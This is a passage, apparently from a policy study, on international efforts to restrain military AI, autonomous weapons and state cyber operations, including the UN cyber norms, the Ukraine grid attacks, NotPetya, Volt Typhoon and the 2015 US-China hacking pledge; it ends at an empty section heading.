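The United States and Russia once tried to share warning data as well as principles. In January 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile launched from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin before officers concluded it was harmless. Russia's satellite coverage also had gaps after the Soviet collapse. In September 1998, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to exchange data on missile launches, and in June 2000, Clinton and President Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

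American and Russian officers were to work there together around the clock. When a country's warning system detected the launch of a ballistic missile or a space rocket, that country would report the time, the general class of missile, the launch area and the direction of flight. For a ballistic missile, it would also report where and when it expected the payload to land. The exchange would first cover the two countries' own launches and later include some by other states.

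The plan was for shared oversight, and each side would have kept sole control of its satellites, radars and weapons. Supplying processed results instead of raw sensor readings eased the trade-off between transparency and security, but a list of the launches a system had detected would still give clues about the ones it had missed.

A temporary version of the centre worked. Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would misread the date, Russian officers joined American officers in Colorado to watch US warning data. While they were there, US sensors detected short-range missiles that Russia fired in its war in Chechnya, and the launches caused no alarm.

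The Moscow centre was due to open in 2001, but negotiators could not agree on who would be liable for accidents or whether Russia could tax the American equipment. These disputes probably explain only part of the failure. In 2006 the two governments settled a similar liability dispute over a programme to dispose of weapons plutonium, yet the centre still did not open. By then the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and relations had worsened. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev tried and failed to revive the plan in 2009.

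The centre would have been most useful for launches not meant as attacks, such as tests, satellites and research rockets. A Russian officer unsure about a radar signal could have compared it with American data. In a real attack the data would have been less reliable, because the attacker could falsify or cut off its own reports. But the centre would still have given leaders a second source of evidence in the few minutes they had, and the Lima statement doesn't provide one. The centre also needed a building, a budget and legal protection for its staff, and a dispute over any of these could stop it, whereas the Lima statement only required Biden and Xi to agree on a sentence.

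### Declarations, summits and UN votes

Wider agreements on military AI have also mostly been statements of principle. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The revised version it issued with other states that November left out the February text's broad wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions. Endorsing states accept measures such as testing systems throughout their use, being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and training staff to avoid automation bias. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

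The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number backed a more detailed blueprint, which included the broader wording on nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima, so China probably objected to the blueprint's scope or to the forum, not to human control over launch.

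Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final text, and the United States and China declined. Delegates partly blamed tension between the United States and its European allies.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on the use of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it.

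A government can oppose the resolution and still want humans to control launch. Global Issues' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) reports the UN's position that humans must make decisions on nuclear use and that integrating AI into nuclear command poses an unacceptable risk. The second claim would count against much of the modernisation that General Cotton described, and a government can reject it while accepting the first. Sun takes roughly this view, regarding a total ban on AI in nuclear command as unrealistic and calling for agreed red lines.

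### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2014, states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In 2019 they accepted principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they have not agreed whether autonomous weapons need new law.

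Pressure for new law grew during 2026. In September the parties agreed on a document that the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, welcomed as a breakthrough (The Hague Insider, *Consensus in Geneva*, 2026). Løvold considered it heavily watered down (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but reports the negotiations in more detail than most news coverage does.

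On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on whether the Geneva talks should move to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted in favour, nine abstained and five voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The majority overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026).

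The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the need for consensus gradually weakened the text. According to Løvold, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

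Russia argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had said that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. JURIST reported that seven countries led the campaign for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

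Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russia, while Løvold and JURIST blame both Russia and the United States. Russia made the last-minute objections Løvold describes, but the United States had voted against negotiations in October and helped soften earlier drafts.

The table shows which of these texts the three largest military powers accepted.

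| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on autonomous weapons, Geneva, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, Lima, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not involved |
| REAIM final text, A Coruña, 2026 | No | No | No |
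| Mandate for more work on autonomous weapons, Geneva, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two Geneva texts are the only ones all three accepted, and any of the three could have blocked them. A veto keeps every major power in the talks, but it also lets the most reluctant one limit what they can agree on.

### Is a promise worth anything if nobody can check it?

One can argue from the repeated game that the Lima statement is worthless. If neither side can detect a breach, q is zero, and the threat of punishment cannot deter cheating. Restraint can then last only if T, the payoff from cheating while the other side restrains itself, is no greater than R, the payoff from mutual restraint, so that neither state gains by cheating.

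Governments may usually have their own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. A leader who let software launch missiles would give up the state's most important decision and risk starting a war by accident. Chinese military publications stress that human commanders make the final decisions, and American law also supports human control. A promise to keep humans in control therefore requires little of either government, though it also changes little if they would have done so anyway.

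One reply is that the statement gives officials a standard to cite. An officer who objects to automating part of the launch process can point to the president's public commitment, and a diplomat can ask how a rival's new system fits with it. It is unknown whether this has ever stopped a project, because governments keep decisions about nuclear command secret. There is better evidence that it has helped diplomacy. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, Sun proposed using the statement as the basis for more detailed rules on assessing and controlling risk. Another Chinese scholar, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, listed limits on AI in nuclear command among the subjects for cooperation.

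The statement offers the least protection when it is most needed. A government that came to believe a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they responded might consider automatic retaliation safer than human control, and T would rise above R. Its rival might not learn of the change until a crisis. Governments can also gradually automate without breaking the promise, by letting AI assess warnings of an attack and choose the options while a person still gives the order.

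Autonomous weapons are a harder case because militaries already have a reason to want them. A drone that needs a human to approve each target can fail when the enemy jams its radio link, while one that chooses its own target can carry on. Giving up that ability would put a military at some disadvantage in any war against a capable opponent. This may explain why Washington could promise human control over nuclear launch and still oppose binding rules for other weapons. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

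China has supported restrictions on autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it described them as weapons that kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started, among other features. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it, like the Lima statement, would be easy to accept and unlikely to change what armies buy.

Supporters of a treaty can point out that law sometimes works without inspections. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban included no system for checking compliance, yet such lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. But armies had little need for blinding lasers and gave them up before they were widely used, whereas armies are already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, according to Stop Killer Robots.

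## The United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace

Governments began to negotiate limits on cyber operations when they were already using them against each other, as happened with autonomous weapons. They still agreed on eleven norms at the United Nations, and in 2026 they opened a permanent body to discuss them. Under one norm, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, which would protect many networks that run on automated control. The norms do not provide for inspections or for punishing states that violate them.

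### From a Russian resolution to eleven norms

In 1998 Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security. Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, had warned that the effects of information weapons might rival those of weapons of mass destruction. American officials suspected that Moscow wanted to restrict a field in which the United States was ahead. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The resolution mainly invited states to submit their views, but the subject has been on the Assembly's agenda since.

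Small groups of government experts did most of the later drafting. Each group usually had 15 to 20 members, who met behind closed doors for about two years and published a report only if all of them agreed (Meyer, 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The first group, in 2004 and 2005, failed to agree. A later group accepted in its 2013 report that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of 20 experts, including one each from the United States, Russia and China, listed the eleven norms.

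Under three of the norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, harm each other's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under another three, they should help a country whose infrastructure is under attack, cooperate against criminals and terrorists, and report software flaws responsibly. Under the rest, they should protect their own infrastructure, keep supply chains free of hidden malicious functions, respect human rights online, work together on stability, and consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident.

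### Breakdown and recovery

The 25 members of the next expert group failed to agree on a report in June 2017 because they disagreed over how international law applies to cyberspace. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that a state may defend itself against a cyber attack, and that the laws of war cover cyber operations in an armed conflict. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Russia and China reportedly resisted too. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that some governments seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits.

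In 2018 the Assembly created two rival forums. Russia proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, and the United States backed another expert group. Both produced agreed reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the eleven norms. A second working group then met for eleven week-long sessions under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. The day before the last meeting, Gafoor (2025) wrote to delegations that the path to consensus was "extremely narrow" and asked them not to request more changes. The delegations adopted the group's report on 11 July 2025.

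Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts and shows that states reached agreement by giving up much of the report's substance. An early draft said when a cyber operation might count as a use of force, but Russia, Cuba, Iran and others had this removed. Many states wanted the report to confirm that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations, but it does little more than repeat an expert group's 2021 call for further study. A list of critical sectors such as health care and energy was removed after Russia opposed it. The United States wanted the report to mention malware that states plant in each other's infrastructure for later use, but could not get consensus. The report's main addition was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly later endorsed.

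### How the Global Mechanism decides

The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles. Each year has one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic group meetings, and each cycle ends with a review conference. Every decision is made by consensus. In practice, the chair reads out a proposal and asks whether anyone objects, and silence counts as agreement. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, by EU Cyber Direct, says this gives every state a de facto veto. It also notes that the earlier groups could put off disputes about their organisation until their mandates ran out, which a permanent body cannot do.

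The veto caused trouble as soon as states met in March 2026 to organise the work. They could not agree on an agenda for July because Iran and Russia wanted one item to follow the wording of a particular paragraph in the founding text, and the European Union and Canada refused, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. States also disagreed about who should appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, considered it her job, and most Western and several African and Asian states supported her. Russia, China, Iran and a few others wanted all members to approve the appointments by consensus.

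The first plenary, held from 20 to 24 July 2026, settled the agenda for 2026 and 2027 within its first hours. López also confirmed her four appointments: Australia and Egypt for one thematic group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the other. Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to the procedure. Delegations added no new norm. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), shows that they spent most of the week making statements on threats, norms, law, confidence-building and assistance.

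Any state can also block an outside organisation from taking part without giving a reason. López told the plenary that she had approached the eight objecting governments and that none had changed its position, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). A speaker for youth groups said more than 60 organisations had been blocked. These exclusions limit what delegates can learn, because companies and technical bodies run much of the infrastructure that the norms are meant to protect.

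The thematic groups were due to hold their first meetings in New York from 7 to 11 December 2026. One is to discuss new threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure, and the other is to discuss the basic skills and institutions that states need to protect it. The groups can recommend measures, but only the plenary can adopt them.

### What the infrastructure norm forbids

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another state's critical infrastructure or disrupts the services it provides to the public. The norm applies only when a state acts "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it covers only activity that is already illegal. Because states disagree about how international law applies to cyber activity, they can also disagree about what the norm forbids.

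Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical and need not publish a list, so an attacker can claim not to have known that a target was off limits. The word "intentionally" in the norm excludes accidents, including harm from an automated program that spreads further than its makers planned. The norm also refers to damage and disruption, so it does not clearly cover an intruder who has gained access to a control system but has not yet damaged or disrupted anything.

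### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by that year's report. On the same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had stolen passwords from three regional distribution companies, and they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so customers could not report the outage. Staff restored power within a few hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

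Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within a week. A private American company, iSight Partners, soon linked the malware to the hacking group Sandworm. The US government sent investigators and published a technical account of the attack, but at first did not say who was responsible.

In December 2016 a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the malware could issue commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses, so it could open breakers without a person operating them. In 2017 researchers at the security companies ESET and Dragos described how the malware worked.

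Western governments took much longer to name a culprit. Britain publicly attributed both attacks to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in February 2020. That July the European Union imposed sanctions on the GRU unit it held responsible, and in October the United States charged six of the unit's officers. The indictment named the officers and described their individual roles, giving far more detail than earlier accusations. Russia has denied involvement and does not extradite its citizens, so the officers are unlikely to stand trial.

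In the repeated game described earlier, a delay of nearly five years would not ruin deterrence alone. If a round lasts a year and d is 0.9, a state that cheats once gains 2, while losing 2 a year starting five years later is equivalent to losing about 12 today. The loss would be that large only if the victim and its allies had valuable cooperation to withdraw, and by 2020 Western governments had already withdrawn much of theirs over Russia's seizure of Crimea. Any further penalty would have to reduce Russia's payoff by at least 0.34 a year, indefinitely, to outweigh the gain. Travel bans and asset freezes on a few intelligence officers probably reduced it by much less.

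### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 the GRU released a program called NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax application that many Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. It spread between computers automatically, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and transport, and forced staff at Chernobyl to measure radiation by hand. It then reached companies abroad through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network, and the White House later estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

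Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, less than eight months after the attack. They published no technical evidence at the time, although private researchers had already found similarities with earlier Sandworm tools. The White House promised "international consequences", and the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it announced sanctions in March. The European sanctions and American indictment of 2020 also covered the attack.

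The norm covers NotPetya's damage inside Ukraine more clearly than its damage elsewhere. The GRU evidently meant to disrupt Ukrainian services but may not have meant to stop container terminals in other countries. The malware spread without anyone approving each infection, and a rule limited to intentional damage covers only part of the harm from such a weapon. In February 2018, the British and American governments called the attack reckless but did not cite the UN norm, and so missed an opportunity to say which rule Russia had broken.

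### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers that they said was working for the Chinese state. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, including on Guam, where the US has important military bases. It rarely installed malware, and instead logged in with stolen credentials and used the administrative tools already on the victims' computers. This made its activity hard to tell from that of ordinary staff.

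In February 2024 the same governments said that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because it had entered organisations with little intelligence value, collected information on how their equipment worked, and moved towards the systems that control that equipment. This is reasonable evidence of preparation, but observers cannot know what order Beijing would give or when.

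The United States responded mainly by trying to remove the intruders. With a court's permission, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that the group had used to hide its traffic. China denied the accusation, and one of its cybersecurity agencies claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. If the report is right, Beijing saw some benefit in letting Washington know it could cause damage.

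Meyer treats the planting of malware in power grids and water systems as a sign that states often break the norms. On a strict reading, though, planting malware does not break this norm unless it causes damage or interrupts a service. The United States tried to have the 2025 report mention such preparations. Had it succeeded, it would have been easier to argue that they do break the norm. A clear ban might also have been inconvenient for the United States. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American forces had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's grid, which President Trump denied.

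Preparation for an attack may be the most worrying stage for a state that relies on automated control. An operator who finds an intruder in the control system cannot easily tell espionage from the first step of an attack, and may have to disconnect equipment to be safe. A norm that applies only after an attack has cut the power gives that operator little help.

### The directory of contacts

The UN's most practical contribution is a directory of officials whom states can contact during a cyber incident. Each participating state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) reports that 92 of the UN's 193 member states had nominated contacts by 9 May 2024, when the directory opened.

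The UN checks the directory with "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message (UNIDIR, 2023). It planned the first test for 10 June 2024. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean calls the tests successful but doesn't give response times or the share of contacts who replied. Even if every contact replied promptly, the tests would show only that somebody reads the messages. During a real attack, that person would also need the authority to investigate and permission to tell a foreign government what had happened.

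States raised similar doubts in July 2026. Argentina argued that the directory's success depends on whether governments trust it enough to use it, according to the United Nations transcript. Vanuatu said that in small administrations the same few officials have to handle this directory, a separate cybercrime network and several regional channels, and it asked for clear guidance on when to use each. Côte d'Ivoire proposed regular simulation exercises under UN auspices, which would test more than whether an address works.

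Governments could use the directory to send a quick warning after an accident with an automated system. But a government cannot tell from the directory's 2024 membership figure whether its main rival will respond. This is one reason some rivals have also made bilateral cyber agreements.

### A treaty, existing law or practical help

Russia, together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, has proposed a binding UN convention on "international information security". The term is broader than the Western "cybersecurity" because it covers hostile information as well as hostile code. In *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action", 2026), Kommersant highlighted the official view that the greatest danger is the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. Western governments fear that such a treaty would help states justify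 censorship.

Russia's demand contrasts with its position on autonomous weapons, where it blocked binding rules and argued that existing law was enough. In 2025, Russian diplomats also resisted language that might have made the current cyber norms look binding. One explanation is that Moscow supports binding rules when it can shape what they cover. A treaty that protected governments from foreign information would benefit Russia, while a strict rule on power grids would expose it to more criticism over Ukraine.

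Western states prefer to apply existing law and carry out the eleven norms before writing more. In 2025 the United States opposed a separate thematic group on international law because some governments had said they would use it to push for new binding obligations. The final report left the question open by mentioning the possible "future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate". Both sides could accept this wording because it does not commit any state to anything. NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, reports that Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July 2026.

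The difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious objection to any cyber treaty. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, told the plenary that observers can count guns and follow troop movements but cannot watch computer code in the same way, according to the United Nations transcript. Malware can be written anywhere and carried on a chip. An inspector would need access to intelligence agencies' computers, which no major power is likely to allow. The existing norms have the same problem, but a state gives up less by accepting a voluntary norm that its rival may secretly break than by accepting a binding treaty.

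Many developing countries are more immediately concerned that they lack the staff and equipment to protect themselves. The African Group and several Latin American states wanted the new forum to give practical help, with predictable funding. They won a thematic group on the subject, although the United States and Canada had opposed one, but they did not get a firm commitment to a UN fund. The European Union says it has committed 140 million euros to such projects (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026).

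This kind of help affects whether the norms work, because a country that cannot detect an intrusion cannot complain of a breach, and one that cannot investigate has to rely on a larger ally's word. Tonga told the July plenary that Australia and New Zealand had helped it after an attack on its health system in 2025 and had joined it in publicly naming those responsible. Such aid raises the chance of detection (q in the earlier game) without requiring rivals to inspect each other, but it may also leave the recipient dependent on the donor's intelligence.

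### What the texts and debates say about AI

The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025) deals with AI mainly in one paragraph on emerging technology. In it, states noted that language models have made it easier to launch malicious operations, including with AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also called for AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure. Negotiators had shortened the paragraph. Indonesia, Mauritius and others wanted more attention to the risks, while the United States and Israel warned against letting the risks overshadow the opportunities.

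The debate had moved on a little by July 2026, when, according to UNIDIR's summary, several delegations described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws automatically and speeds up attacks. France, Japan and Brazil were among those that raised the subject. Other speakers asked the Global Mechanism not to repeat the work of other UN bodies on AI. Avoiding duplication is sensible, but AI in a power grid could then go undiscussed if the cyber forum regards it as an AI question and the AI forum regards it as a security question.

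These discussions mostly concern people who use AI to attack. The eleven norms fit less well when software takes harmful action that no government chose. The infrastructure norm applies to intentional damage, and the territorial norm applies to states that knowingly allow wrongful acts. A government whose defensive AI shut down a foreign network could say, perhaps truthfully, that it neither intended the damage nor knew about it. States could close part of this gap without a new norm, for example by agreeing that a government should stop such a system and warn the victim once it learns of the harm.

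### Do the norms restrain anyone?

Before the eleven norms existed, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011) that the major powers disagree about which operations to ban, that the United States would not want to give up its own, and that nobody could verify compliance because attackers are so hard to identify. Alex Grigsby of the Council on Foreign Relations was similarly pessimistic about the UN talks in *The End of Cyber Norms* (2017). He argued that the collapse of that year's expert group reflected a disagreement between Washington and its rivals about the purpose of rules, which better drafting could not fix.

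Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis think this kind of criticism expects the wrong thing from norms. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a norm as a shared expectation about proper behaviour that people build over time through incentives, persuasion and socialisation. On this view, the repeated meetings matter as much as the text, because officials learn what others expect and begin to explain their actions in those terms. Joseph Nye adds in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (2022) that states may observe norms out of prudence, concern for their reputation or pressure at home. He notes that the first nuclear arms agreements took nearly two decades to reach.

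Later events have weakened parts of both arguments. The UN process recovered from its failure in 2017, and rival governments adopted reports together in 2021 and 2025. Identifying attackers has also proved easier than Goldsmith expected. Western governments took more than four years to name the GRU as responsible for the first attack on Ukraine's grid, but less than eight months to do so for NotPetya, and five of them named China on the day they made Volt Typhoon public. But the 2025 report says less about the law than many states wanted, and faster accusations have not brought heavier penalties. Volt Typhoon had been in some networks for years before anyone accused it.

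Russia and China generally deny such operations instead of claiming a right to carry them out. With or without UN norms, a state has practical reasons to deny an attack, such as avoiding retaliation and protecting its methods. Supporters of norms can also take the denials as a sign that both governments see a disadvantage in admitting the operations. The reported conversation in Geneva suggests that this disadvantage may be small when a threat is useful.

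No major power is known to have used a cyberattack to black out another in peacetime. The norm might have contributed to this, but fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation and would deter such attacks even without the norm. The known blackouts caused by cyberattacks happened in Ukraine, which Russia had already invaded, so they are little evidence of whether the norm restrains states at peace. They do show that the norm did not protect a weaker country from a neighbour already fighting it.

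Nye's comparison with nuclear weapons is hard to test, because supporters can always say the norms need more time. Nuclear agreements also became easier to keep once governments could count missiles by satellite, and there is no comparable way to verify cyber operations. The evidence so far supports a modest version of the slow-growth argument. The norms have given governments a common basis for complaints, but there is no clear case in which they stopped an attack. Such a case might be secret, if an official cited the norms to argue successfully against an operation.

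Meyer suggests that states should review each other's compliance, as they already do for human rights at the UN. Governments would have to explain in public how they apply each norm, and others could question them about known intrusions. This would be a weak form of shared oversight, since no inspector would enter a network, but it might make a breach more damaging to a state's reputation. The Global Mechanism could adopt such a review only by consensus, so a government that wanted to hide its conduct could block it.

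## Cyber deals between the United States, China and Russia

Two governments can write a more precise agreement than all 193 members of the United Nations can, and either can threaten a penalty without consulting other countries. The United States has tried bilateral deals with both of its main rivals. In 2015 it persuaded China to renounce one kind of hacking. With Russia it set up lines of communication for cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2021 it tried to put a list of targets off limits.

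### A promise about trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) use the same wording, so neither government could later claim to have accepted a different text.

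The promise still allowed most spying. Either government could hack the other's ministries and armed forces, or steal a company's designs for military use. The United States wanted to continue this kind of spying, and asked China to stop only what American agencies said they did not do themselves. The promise did not cover sabotage either. Volt Typhoon's later intrusions into American power and water systems did not break it, because the hackers were preparing to disrupt those systems, not stealing trade secrets.

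The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue, to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. It would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. A hotline would let officials take disputed requests to a higher level, so it was more for complaints than for crises. The Chinese participants were to come from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator. The list did not mention the army, although the only Chinese officials the United States had charged with this kind of theft were army officers.

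American pressure had been building for more than two years. In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, published evidence that a unit of the People's Liberation Army had been stealing from companies for years. Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking then weakened Washington's position. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain.

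On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) reported that he renewed the threat of sanctions with Xi standing beside him and asked, "Are words followed by action?" Sanctions on companies suited the offence because China was never likely to hand over its officers, but a company that sells abroad can lose customers and access to banks.

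### FireEye's count of intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the best-known evidence on whether China kept the promise. The company reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. The groups had more than 70 intrusions under way in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the promise.

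These figures probably exaggerate the fall. FireEye's monthly graph counts active intrusions, so the number drops when a victim removes an old intruder as well as when hackers stop breaking in. Recent months also look quieter than they were, because victims often take months to notice an intruder. A break-in from April 2016 might have been discovered only after FireEye published its report that June. The company also depends largely on what it can see through its own customers.

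The hacking continued. From September 2015 to June 2016, 13 Chinese groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Researchers had tracked 60 or 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but the counts are not quite comparable because the 13 exclude groups that attacked only other regions. One group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to take it. Three others broke into four companies that made semiconductors or chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye did not see them steal anything.

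Cases like these are hard to classify as breaches. Navigation software has military and commercial uses, and FireEye acknowledged that an observer often cannot tell military spying from commercial spying without knowing what happened to the data. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that a senior Obama administration official was not ready to say so, although he said the second round of the ministerial dialogue had gone well.

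### Why the intrusions fell

The main decline in hacking was already under way before the promise of September 2015, and the indictment of May 2014 fits its timing better. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly meant to avoid bad publicity. FireEye's Kevin Mandia also gave the threat of sanctions some of the credit, but it can explain only the later part of the decline, because Obama did not sign the sanctions order until spring 2015.

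One group's behaviour suggests that somebody chose to spare American targets. The group had broken into several American organisations up to 2014 and then apparently stopped, but it kept attacking organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. It also kept hijacking servers in the United States, presumably for use against others. If it had simply lost staff or skill, its attacks would have declined everywhere. However, another group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016, so any order to hold back did not reach every group.

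Another possible explanation is the reorganisation of China's military. Xi was bringing cyber operations under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for their own ends. Officers who had been hacking companies on the side would have had good reason to stop. Some of these changes came before the decline, such as Xi taking charge of a new leadership group on internet security in February 2014. But the largest, which placed military cyber operations in a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, about a year and a half after the decline began.

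If reorganisation was the main cause, hacking should have returned once the new arrangements were in place, perhaps from a different agency, and this is roughly what happened. The five men American prosecutors charged in 2014 were soldiers, while the hackers they charged in late 2018 had ties to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. The ministry was also one of the bodies China had assigned to the dialogue on cybercrime.

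Better concealment probably explains part of the fall. In December 2018 the United States charged two members of APT10, a group it said had been active since about 2006, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The group broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach their clients in at least a dozen countries. A client may not notice an intruder who arrives through a trusted supplier, so FireEye could have missed many of these victims.

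However, concealment probably does not explain the whole fall. FireEye found that groups changed their tools at different times, often after somebody had exposed them, and saw no coordinated move to new methods. Reuters reported in 2018 that Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, and his agency does not have to rely on victims noticing a break-in.

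The fall was therefore probably real but smaller than FireEye's figures suggest. Public exposure, the indictment and Xi's reforms can explain why it began, and the agreement may have prolonged it. A better test would compare American companies with companies in countries where China had made no such promise, but FireEye published only a combined monthly count.

### How the promise ended

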